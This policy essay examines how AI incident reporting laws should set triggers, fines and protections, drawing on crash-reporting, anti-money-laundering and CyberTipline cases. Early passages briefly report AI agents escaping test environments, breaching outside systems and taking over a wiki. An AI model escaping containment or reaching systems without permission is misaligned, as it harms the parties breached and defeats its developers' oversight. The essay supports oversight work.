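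California's attorney general still sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state's own reporting law had not required OpenAI to tell it about the hack. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies themselves and the companies their agents had breached.

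### What would replace it

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web, the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" brings in near misses, but the other conditions keep the category small, perhaps too small. A trigger with this wording might have missed the agents that took over the German wiki, because they probably exposed nobody's confidential information. It would also miss a model that defeats its developer's internal controls but never reaches an outside system.

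California's own November proposals would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as after release, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. They would also expand incident reporting, though the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) gives no new wording for the reporting trigger. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

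The risk of receiving too many reports is a weak argument against widening this law. The governor's announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If there were 50 and developers reported them all, a first pass and a full review of each would take about 310 hours, or a fifth of one analyst's year. One evaluator can account for a good part of such a total. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in ten test runs. Because the institute is a government body and ran those tests itself, a law that binds only developers would produce a report only if the institute told the developer and the developer then filed one.

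### Two triggers that regulators revised

Regulators in two other fields started with broad triggers and later moved to narrow them.

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its Standing General Order on crashes involving automated driving. The order covers vehicles that drive themselves and vehicles whose driver-assistance system can steer and control speed while a human supervises. Companies had to report serious crashes within a day of learning of them, and less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles once a month.

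| | 2021 order | Since the amendment of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | 1 day | 5 days |
| Driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence is that a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a self-driving vehicle | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000 |

Under the order, a company only has to check whether the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, which the car's own records can often show. It doesn't have to decide whether the automation caused the crash, so the order avoids the hardest question in the EU's definition. The test brings in some crashes that the automation had nothing to do with, such as when another driver runs into the back of a stationary car, but it leaves companies much less room to argue that a crash does not qualify. An AI law could use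 a similar test, such as whether a model had access to an affected system in the hour before a failure, and leave the question of cause to the office that receives the report.

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, contained only 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving self-driving vehicles over roughly ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer or the police tell them. Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about, so those with better monitoring file more reports. NHTSA warned readers not to use the counts to compare manufacturers' safety.

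The Department of Transportation presented the 2025 change as a cut in red tape. Overload can't have been the main reason for narrowing the trigger, since there were about 50 reports a month. The change probably lost little information about severe crashes, because deaths, hospital treatment, air bag deployments and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists all remain reportable. But it ended required reporting for a group of moderate driver-assistance crashes that could have revealed a fault before it injured someone.

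Data breach notices are far more numerous. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. An organisation that is unsure will therefore tend to notify. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, or about 132,000 for the year.

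In November 2025, in a companion bill to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed limiting the duty to breaches likely to cause a high risk and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Organisations must already tell the people affected when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, so one assessment would determine whether to notify the authority and whether to tell those people. The proposal would also reverse the default, since an organisation unsure whether the risk was high would no longer have to notify. Authorities would have fewer trivial notices to handle, but they would find it harder to spot an organisation with repeated small breaches.

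NHTSA has been able to revise its trigger three times since 2021 because it acts by administrative order. Changing California's definition or Article 3(49) requires new legislation. That is a reason to put the categories of event in the law and leave the numerical thresholds to a regulator, who can adjust them after seeing a year of reports.

### When a report is worth reading

These examples leave open where a threshold should be. Suppose first that the office can hire as many analysts as it needs. Let $q$ be the chance that a report concerns a serious incident, $L$ the loss that the office would avoid by acting on a serious incident, and $c$ the cost of reading the report. The report is worth having if

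$$q L > c$$

In the example office, a first pass and a full review together take 6.25 hours. At an invented rate of $100 an hour for an analyst, reading a report costs $625. If acting on a serious incident avoids an average loss of $1 million (also an invented figure), a report is worth reading whenever its chance of being serious exceeds 0.0625%, or 1 in 1,600. By this reasoning almost any trigger is too narrow, though a fuller calculation would add what the company spends on preparing the report.

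But the office can complete only 2,000 full reviews a year. An hour spent on one report is an hour that another report doesn't get, so the cost of reading is really the value of the report left unread. Suppose the office reviews the most promising reports first, and the last one it gets to has a 2% chance of being serious. Reviewing that report is worth $20,000 on average. A new report has to be worth more than this to deserve its place. It also takes up a first pass, which costs one twenty-fourth of a full review. If $q_m$ and $L_m$ are the chance and the avoidable loss for the report that would lose its place, the rule becomes

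$$q L > q_m L_m + \frac{q_m L_m}{24}$$

The right-hand side comes to about $20,830. The new report is worth having only if its chance of being serious is above about 2.1%, or 1 in 48. Limited capacity has made the threshold 33 times as high.

| Chance that the report is serious | Expected value | Worth having with unlimited staff (cost $625) | Worth having with ten analysts (cost about $20,830) |
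|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | No | No |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| 3% | $30,000 | Yes | Yes |

With unlimited staff, a report with a 0.5% chance returns eight times what it costs to read. But if there are only ten analysts, the report will never reach a full review, so reading it only uses up 15 minutes that were worth about $830 elsewhere.

The rule also depends on $L$, so a less likely event can still qualify if the stakes are high enough. If prompt action would avoid a $100 million loss from an incident, a report with a 1 in 1,000 chance of describing such an incident is worth $100,000 and easily qualifies. This supports the EU's choice to accept suspicion alone as grounds for reporting when someone has died.

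A legislator has to decide on whole categories of event, but a category with a low average chance of being serious may still be worth including if analysts can pick out the serious reports on a first pass. Suppose a wider trigger would bring in 1,000 extra reports, five of them serious. Their average chance of being serious is 0.5%, so they would be excluded under the table. The first passes take 250 hours, the equivalent of about 42 full reviews. Now suppose that analysts pick out 50 of the 1,000 for full review, and that these include four of the five serious cases. The office gives up about 92 other reviews in total. At 2% each, those would have found about 1.8 serious incidents, fewer than the four found through the wider trigger. If the first pass picked out only one of the five, the wider trigger would leave the office worse off.

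The office can therefore set a broader trigger for reporting if it can sort reports well from a quick read, which depends partly on the form companies fill in.

The large gap between the two thresholds could also be an argument for hiring. Another analyst would cost about $150,000 a year and complete 250 more reviews. If each review had a 2% chance of finding a serious incident, the analyst would find five a year and avoid $5 million in losses. The chance would be somewhat lower, because each extra review would go to a less promising report than the one before. Still, an office in this position should ask for more staff before asking for a narrower trigger. The limited-capacity rule is for offices whose request for staff has been refused, or that can't recruit people with the right skills quickly enough.

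Real offices will not know $q$ or $L$ precisely, especially in their first year. They can estimate $q$ for each category of event by reviewing a random sample of reports in full. This only works for events that companies already report, so an office that starts with too narrow a trigger gets no evidence about the events it excludes.

### Near misses

The decision rule is hardest to apply to near misses, because nobody was harmed and the losses that reporting would prevent are from future events that may never happen.

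The main argument for collecting near-miss reports is that serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly. Suppose a type of AI system causes two serious accidents a year, and a design change then doubles the risk, so that four occur the next year. Four or more would happen by chance about 14% of the time even if the risk hadn't changed, so a regulator couldn't be confident that anything was wrong. If the same system also has 200 near misses a year and these rise to 400, chance would not plausibly explain the increase. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses as part of how they detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

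This argument assumes that near misses and accidents have the same causes. That is plausible for an AI agent that keeps exceeding its permissions but has so far done so only where little was at stake. It is less plausible for a catastrophe that involves a capability no earlier model had. The number of reported near misses also depends on how hard companies look for them, so it could double just because the largest company installed a better monitor.

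A reporting trigger that requires actual damage also comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared California's law with the EU's and found that neither requires near misses to be reported or allows a case to be escalated on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

The main argument against requiring companies to report near misses is the volume of reports. If the requirement led the example office's 600 companies to report every possible incident they detect, instead of one in five, the office would receive 60,000 reports a year and have no time left for full reviews. Unlike airlines, AI companies can also generate near misses automatically, around the clock. Each time a filter blocks a request for dangerous information, something bad could have happened and didn't.

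It is also hard to define "could have caused harm" so that companies apply it consistently. One company may count every blocked request while another counts only cases where the last safeguard failed, and their totals would then be poor measures of how safe their products are. A full collection of near misses is also a security risk because it shows which attacks almost work. Companies also worry that a frank account of a close call will be used against them, a concern that depends largely on penalties and legal protections.

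Most of these objections apply to a duty to report each near miss separately and soon. A system can require urgent notices for serious events and periodic summaries for the rest. NHTSA's order has worked similarly since 2021, with one deadline for serious crashes and another for minor crashes of self-driving vehicles. California could extend the periodic reporting it already requires under SB 53, in which large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries cover the company's view of its risks rather than actual events, but they could also include a table of near misses.

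First passes on the 48,000 extra reports would take the example office 12,000 hours. If each of the 600 companies instead sent a summary every six months, reading the 1,200 summaries at an hour each would take 1,200 hours, and the office could still complete 1,800 full reviews instead of 2,000. Quarterly summaries would double the reading time and reduce full reviews to 1,600.

| Treatment of near misses | Hours spent on them | Full reviews possible |
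|---|---|---|
| Not reported | 0 | 2,000 |
| Summary every six months | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Summary every three months | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Individual reports | 12,000 | 0 |

Summaries lose detail, and a company can bury an alarming event in one line of a long table. The office therefore needs the right to ask for the records behind any entry. It also needs rules on how companies count events, since one summary may merge many of them.

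Some near misses are too urgent for a summary, and the law has to specify them. One candidate, suggested by the 2026 break-ins, is any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage. A company can usually confirm such access within days, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe or waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt. The system's owner may also need an immediate warning, because the model could still have access.

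## How penalties and protections change what companies report

The trigger determines what a company should report, but what it actually reports also depends on what it expects to lose by filing or by staying silent.

Regulators can fine American banks for failing to report a suspicious transaction, but they rarely penalize them for filing a useless report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites penalties of $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. FinCEN estimated that completing a report took a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours. An officer who is unsure about a customer therefore has good reason to file, which leads to defensive reporting. Nobody knows how many of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports filed in fiscal 2025 were defensive.

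### How high fines can make reports useless

Takáts's model follows a single transfer of money through four steps:

1. The bank pays to monitor the transfer and gets a signal, either high or low. Laundering usually produces a high signal and honest transfers usually produce a low one. The signal is private, because a short report can't convey everything the bank knows.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transfer, which also costs money.
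3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Reporting an honest transfer carries no penalty.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. It gets a high signal on 180 transfers, half of them laundering, and a low signal on the other 820, of which 10 are laundering.

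Suppose also that the government can carry out 82 investigations. If the bank reports only the 180 high-signal transfers, the government's best strategy is to use about 74 investigations on those and 8 on the rest, which catches 37 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the reports contain no information, so the government has to spread its investigations evenly and catches about 8 launderers, the same as if the bank had reported nothing.

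The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Say a report costs the bank $100. If the bank leaves a low-signal transfer unreported, it pays a fine only if the transfer is laundering (1 chance in 82) and the government investigates it (1 in 100). The combined chance is 1 in 8,200, so once the fine exceeds $820,000 it is cheaper to report the transfer. The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $18 per transfer, a bank facing a fine below $40,000 saves money by not monitoring at all. In general, the fine $F$ produces selective reporting if

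$$\frac{p\,c + m}{\alpha\,\delta\,I_0} \;\le\; F \;\le\; \frac{c}{\beta_0\,I_0}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a report, $m$ the cost of monitoring, $p$ the share of transfers with a high signal, $\alpha$ the share that are laundering and $\delta$ the accuracy of the signal. $I_0$ is the chance that the government investigates an unreported transfer, and $\beta_0$ is the chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering.

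The table gives the bank's expected cost per transfer under each policy. The bank picks the cheapest.

| Fine | No monitoring | Report high signals only | Report everything | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $4 | $36 | $118 | 8 |
| $100,000 | $100 | $46 | $118 | 37 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $136 | $118 | 8 |

Takáts's two main remedies are to lower the fine and to charge the bank a fee for each report, since each report makes all the others less informative and the bank doesn't bear that loss. In the example, a $100 fee would make selective reporting the cheapest policy again even with a $1 million fine, at $154 per transfer against $218 for reporting everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee works by making each extra report cost more. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting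 record.

The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, which raises the chance of a fine, so a once-moderate fine becomes excessive. By this reasoning, the higher fines that followed the Patriot Act of 2001 were a mistake.

Much of this depends on each report being a plain yes or no. If banks marked each report as strong or weak, and had a reason to do so honestly, the government could start with the strong ones, and a large number of weak reports would do much less damage.

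### Evidence from banks

Takáts compares the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and 45,000 a year afterwards. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions increasingly saw filing as the way to avoid scrutiny, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

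FinCEN's warning is good evidence that banks filed defensively, but the prosecution figures are weaker evidence that defensive filing did harm. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fines in 2002, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Many federal investigators also moved to terrorism cases after the attacks of September 2001.

By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that on-site inspections of Italian banks increased reporting, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention. They compared banks before and after inspections and found that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

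The Italian result is consistent with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting until the fine reaches its upper limit, because Italian banks may have been below that limit. Inspections are also more precise than fines, because an inspector can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, while a fine for a missed case punishes only the outcome.

A second objection is that investigators searching FinCEN's database may still find an unread report useful years later. In Takáts's model, a report only helps the government choose what to investigate now. In a searchable archive, a million irrelevant reports do little harm to someone who looks up one name. This objection is much weaker for an AI incident office that must act within days.

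### FinCEN's attempt to reward results

In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance that removed some reasons to file defensively. A bank does not have to report a customer just because a cash transaction is close to $10,000, the amount above which it must file a separate, automatic report. It also does not have to write down why it decided against filing a suspicious activity report. Documenting every such decision can make not filing almost as much work as filing.

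FinCEN (2026) went further in April, proposing a rule meant to make anti-money-laundering programs more effective. According to FinCEN's summary, once a bank has properly established its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank runs it, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. In Takáts's terms, the proposal lowers the chance of a fine, which affects a bank's decision about a doubtful transfer in the same way a smaller fine would.

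The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Regulators have continued to impose large penalties for deliberate violations. In August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the bank secrecy law.

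Critics doubt that regulators can judge a bank by results. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* (2026) points out that a bank controls the quality of its monitoring and reporting, but not whether the police use a report well, prosecutors bring a case, or the report proves valuable months later. It also argues that programs usually fail because small weaknesses build up, and that the proposal would make it harder for regulators to step in before the damage is obvious.

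The first criticism applies even more strongly to AI incident reports. The example office can fully review only one report in six, so most reports would lead to no action, however good they were. If the office rated companies by how often their reports led to action, the ratings would partly reflect its own staffing. Rating companies on what they control would be fairer, such as whether a report is complete, arrives on time and agrees with the company's own records.

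### Why AI developers may stay silent

Incentives can lead to under-reporting as well as over-filing. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight escalation criteria to ten cases. They found that for most types of incident, only the developer can see the danger before harm occurs, and the developer has the least institutional incentive to report it. They call this detection asymmetry. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a weapon but never learn what that person did next. Anyone who later sees the harm may not know that a model was involved.

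A company may choose not to report an incident because a report can start an investigation, give plaintiffs evidence and cause bad publicity. If nobody outside the company knows about the incident, staying silent has no consequences unless outsiders later find out. The company may also have a more innocent reason for not reporting, such as doubt about whether the AI system caused the harm.

Researchers have measured under-reporting more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reports of drug side effects with counts from other methods. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, which would make the true number about 17 times the number reported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

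These figures mostly describe doctors and other health workers, who usually face no penalty for not reporting and gain little from it except saved time. AI developers have automated monitoring and, increasingly, a legal duty to report, but they also have much more to lose from a report, so their reporting rate could be higher or lower.

A company can over-report and under-report at the same time. Its lawyers may report hundreds of trivial events to show that it cooperates, while its executives argue about whether a serious and embarrassing one meets the reporting trigger. The office can't tell from the volume of reports that anything is missing.

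### How one missed case lowered OpenAI's threshold

After a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI changed its rules on when to tell the police about a user. These referrals are not AI incident reports. Gomez and colleagues included the case among their ten, but it did not meet their criteria because they treated ChatGPT as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of the harm. But OpenAI faced the same choice as a company deciding whether to report a doubtful incident.

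In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in British Columbia for possible violent misuse. The company banned the account without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Republic reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company had found no credible or imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

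Just over two weeks later, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it would have passed the messages to the police under its new guidelines, as Osman reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026). Under the criteria it published in April, a referral still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the user does not have to spell out a target, a means and a time. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

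The letter to the minister confirms that the threshold fell. The 200 referrals average about two a day, which is not a large volume. The effect of the lower threshold on the number and quality of referrals is unknown, because OpenAI has published neither an earlier figure nor how many of the 200 led to charges.

Still, companies face strong pressure to refer more users to the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging that the company's reviewers had recommended telling the police and that its leaders overruled them. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts the province's suit as the 38th over the shooting in the same California court. The suit's first claim relies on a 1976 ruling that psychotherapists have a duty to protect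 people whom a patient threatens. No court has yet applied that ruling to an AI company.

Suppose missing an attack would cost a company $100 million in damages and lost business, and referring a user to the police costs it $100 in staff time (both figures are invented). A company that considered only its own costs would refer any user with more than a one in a million chance of carrying out an attack. The police would have to deal with almost all of the mistaken referrals, and some would affect innocent users.

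A referral can have serious consequences for the person named. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says investigators received only his messages and none of ChatGPT's replies. The referral was well worth making if it prevented a murder, but if it was mistaken, it put an innocent man in custody, and OpenAI is far less likely to face 38 lawsuits over such a mistake.

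### Tools for changing what companies report

Legislators can make silence more expensive, careless filing more expensive, or honest filing safer.

| Tool | Effect on volume | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for not reporting | Raises it | Improves it until the fine is so high that companies report everything |
| Fee per report, or penalty for careless filing | Lowers it | Improves it if companies over-file, but may suppress serious reports if they don't |
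| Protection for reports made in good faith | Raises it | Brings franker reports, along with more doubtful ones |
| Protection for reasonable decisions not to report | Lowers it | Removes doubtful reports, but gives companies an excuse |
| Confidentiality | Raises it | Brings more detail, which outsiders can't check |
| Publicly naming poor filers | Depends on what the office counts | Improves it if the office measures quality |
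| Ban on using a report to punish its filer | Raises it | Brings franker reports, at the cost of accountability |

The example office could charge a fee of about $830 per report, the value of the other work that each first pass displaces. A company that files 20 reports a year would then pay about $16,600. But charging a company to report a death would be hard to defend, and a fee makes sense only where over-filing is the main problem. Penalties for careless filing have a similar drawback, because an early report written in a hurry will often contain mistakes. They should therefore apply to repeated failures, such as sending unchecked detector output.

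American law protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. This encourages filing but doesn't protect an officer who decides, with good reason, that a transaction is not suspicious. To reduce defensive reporting, a law also has to protect that decision. A regulator could agree not to fine a company for failing to report if it kept a short record of its reasons at the time and those reasons were sensible given what it knew. FinCEN's 2025 guidance dropped the paperwork for decisions not to file because banks make so many of them. A frontier developer makes far fewer such decisions, so keeping a short record of each would be manageable.

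Confidentiality rules for AI incident reports have to be narrow enough that companies can still discuss the incident itself. According to Morrison Foerster, American regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they must keep the existence of a suspicious activity report secret but may discuss the underlying facts with the customer. Without the same distinction, an AI developer whose model had broken into another company's servers could cite confidentiality as a reason not to warn the victim.

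Publicly naming companies can easily backfire if an office publishes only the number of reports each one filed, because companies with better monitoring file more reports, as happened in NHTSA's crash data. Publishing the share of each company's reports that were late or lacked essential details would pressure careless filers without punishing honest ones.

Some systems prevent the authorities from using a report against whoever filed it. In January 2025 a subcommittee advising India's government proposed a national database of AI incidents that would not be used to penalize those who report. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The American cyber incident law, CIRCIA, generally bars regulators from taking enforcement action based solely on a report, but it still lets them act on evidence from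 other sources. A similar rule for AI would remove one reason not to report without giving companies immunity for the incident itself.

### What the fines in California and New York are likely to do

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

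Whether these fines produce defensive reporting depends on how likely a company is to pay them. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue thinks outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering an unreported incident. The table gives its expected fine for not reporting, assuming the maximum penalty.

| Law | Event that is certainly reportable | Event with a 2% chance of being reportable |
|---|---|---|
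| SB 53, or RAISE for a first violation | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| RAISE for a later violation | $150,000 | $3,000 |
| EU AI Act | $15 million | $300,000 |

A $1,000 fine is barely more than the cost of legal advice on whether to report a doubtful event, so the American fines alone are unlikely to cause over-reporting. Even for an event that clearly qualifies, a $50,000 fine may be less than the company expects to lose through publicity and lawsuits if it reports. The state laws are therefore more likely to produce too few reports than too many. The EU's maximum fine is high enough to make defensive reporting worthwhile, although regulators seldom impose it.

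SB 53 also includes some of these protections. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith. But it doesn't stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. Its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

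New York may have a stronger tool than the fines in the RAISE Act. In July 2026 its Department of Financial Services, which will house the office that receives RAISE reports, obtained a $50 million penalty from Swedbank. According to Morrison Foerster, the penalty was for withholding information from the regulator rather than for weak controls on money laundering. The department used banking-law powers that don't cover AI developers as such, but the same approach could work for AI. A moderate fine for a late or mistaken report and a much larger one for deliberately hiding an incident would punish concealment without giving companies a reason to report every doubtful event.

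Raising the chance of discovery would also help. If inspections raised it from 5% to 50%, the expected fine for hiding a clearly reportable incident under SB 53 would go from $50,000 to $500,000. The expected fine for a doubtful event would also rise tenfold, to $10,000, which could encourage defensive reporting. An inspector can limit this by accepting reasonable decisions not to report, which isn't possible if fines depend only on whether a company missed a case.

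## Designing the form and checking reports before they are filed

An incident report's usefulness depends on what the company puts in it and whether anyone has checked it. Reports to the CyberTipline have been less useful when companies neglected either.

NCMEC classifies a report as a referral if it contains enough information for police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It classifies a report as informational if it contains too little information, or concerns a viral image that companies have already reported many times. In 2025 NCMEC made more than 18.8 million referrals and marked more than 4.5 million reports as informational. The two figures add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, perhaps because some reports went to more than one agency.

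More than 10% of the tech industry's reports in 2025, or at least 2.1 million, did not contain enough information to work out where the offence took place. Federal police can still look at these reports, but NCMEC can't send them to the local force that could visit the child or the suspect.

### Why complete reports can still be hard to rank

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises interviews that Stanford researchers held in 2024 with 66 people at online platforms, police forces, civil society groups and NCMEC. Police officers had more reports than they could investigate, but their main difficulty was choosing among them. An officer might have two reports that each describe one person uploading one illegal image, and be unable to tell from them which would lead to a child the uploader is currently abusing and which would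 lead nowhere.

*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes a typical morning when a detective finds eight new reports. Three concern the same well-known meme, which shows a child who does not need rescue, and closing them takes 15 minutes. The CyberTipline form has a "Potential Meme" checkbox that would have moved them to the informational pile, but many companies don't tick it.

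The study found several causes:

- Executives were unwilling to spend engineers' time on filling in the form's fields accurately.
- Staff turnover was high, and new staff had no written guidance on what a useful report contains.
- NCMEC was slow to improve its own technology, partly because tech companies hired away its engineers.
- A court had ruled in 2016 that NCMEC counts as part of the government, so it was wary of telling companies what to look for or report.

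The interviews also suggested that for a report to be usable, police need information about the victim and the offender (above all the IP address used for the upload), the file or chat itself, and the time of the incident, with an explanation of what that time refers to.

### What has changed since 2024

Companies had often deleted the evidence by the time police asked for it. The REPORT Act fixed this problem by requiring them to keep reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The Act also allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines, and NCMEC published its *REPORT Act Guidelines* (2024) that October.

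NCMEC has also become more willing to criticise companies by name. In March 2026 it sent Senator Chuck Grassley a list of faults at eight companies that together filed 81% of the previous year's reports. Grassley opened an inquiry and published the list, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises. By August, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), NCMEC reported that all eight had made substantial changes. The table covers five of the companies.

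| Company | Reports in 2025 | Main fault | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect in any report | People check detections before filing |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Chat reports with little substance | More chat history and more labels |
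| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% at first unusable, for lack of user details | Refiled its earlier reports with those details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% contained any location | Refiled about 7,000 reports and promised 54,000 more |

Grindr's share had been 35% in 2024, so the quality of a company's reports can fall sharply within a year. The August update describes new practices but not results, and it is too early to know how many more reports police can use. Still, public exposure seems to have led the companies to make changes they had not made when asked privately. They had known about some of these faults for a long time, and TikTok had told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem.

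Companies must report to NCMEC but may leave out most of the details, so NCMEC has to persuade them to include more. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026), a software library for filing reports automatically, has fields for details ranging from device identifiers to earlier reports on the same account. Its sample report includes only the type of incident, the time, the name of the person reporting and an attached file. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a summary of its policy position, calls for legal incentives for companies to add details of the user and the victim. Legislators writing AI incident laws can avoid this problem by making a few essential fields compulsory from the start.

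### Amazon's million false reports

Amazon's reports from 2025 are the clearest example of a company filing unchecked detector output. Before training its AI models, Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web for known child abuse images. The software computed a short code, called a hash, from each file and compared it with the codes of known images. A loose setting also accepts similar codes, which can catch edited copies but also flags unrelated pictures. Amazon deliberately chose a loose setting, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. The company said it over-reported to avoid missing something, which is defensive reporting.

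The scans produced 1,098,047 reports. Amazon later had people review them, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives. The precision of the reports was therefore

$$\frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047} \approx 0.40\%$$

or about one correct report in 251. The detector was not a bad one by the usual measures. Even if Amazon scanned only two billion items, the software wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, a specificity of more than 99.9%. Illegal images were so rare in the data that this was nowhere near enough.

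If the example office received these reports, first passes alone would take its ten analysts more than 18 years. Amazon could have checked them much faster because it has the images and the office doesn't. At one minute per image (an invented figure), checking them would take Amazon about 18,300 hours, a fifteenth of the time the office would need.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports included neither the images nor their hashes. The reports also lacked any location or suspect, so police could not act on any of them, including the 4,376 that were correct.

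Amazon defended its handling of these reports in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. The company said it told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, and that filing them through a separate channel kept them from diluting its other reports. This is reasonable, since Amazon's other services filed about 22,000 reports in 2025, which would have made up only 2% of a combined stream. Because the scans had their own account, NCMEC could set them aside in bulk.

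But Amazon had warned NCMEC only that the reports would be incomplete, not that nearly all of them would be wrong. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026, after a year of receiving about 3,000 such reports a day. Amazon had also told journalists that it lacked the data for an actionable report. In a letter to Grassley that April, however, Amazon (2026) said it had since found web addresses for confirmed images, where available, and passed them to NCMEC.

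A receiving office could prevent a repeat of Amazon's case by requiring any company that files in bulk to check a random sample of its flags by hand first and report the result. Checking 50 flags would have taken Amazon less than a day. If none of the 50 is correct, then very probably fewer than 6% of the detector's flags are correct, and the company should fix the detector or check every flag before filing.

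### How one checkbox misled the press and Congress

Amazon's reports also distorted public debate, because of a checkbox on the CyberTipline form labelled "Generative AI". The technical instructions define the box as meaning that a file's content is believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies ticked it for several different situations:

- a user generated an illegal image with an AI model
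- a user asked a model for one, in words alone
- a user uploaded a real image as part of a prompt
- the company found a real image in its training data

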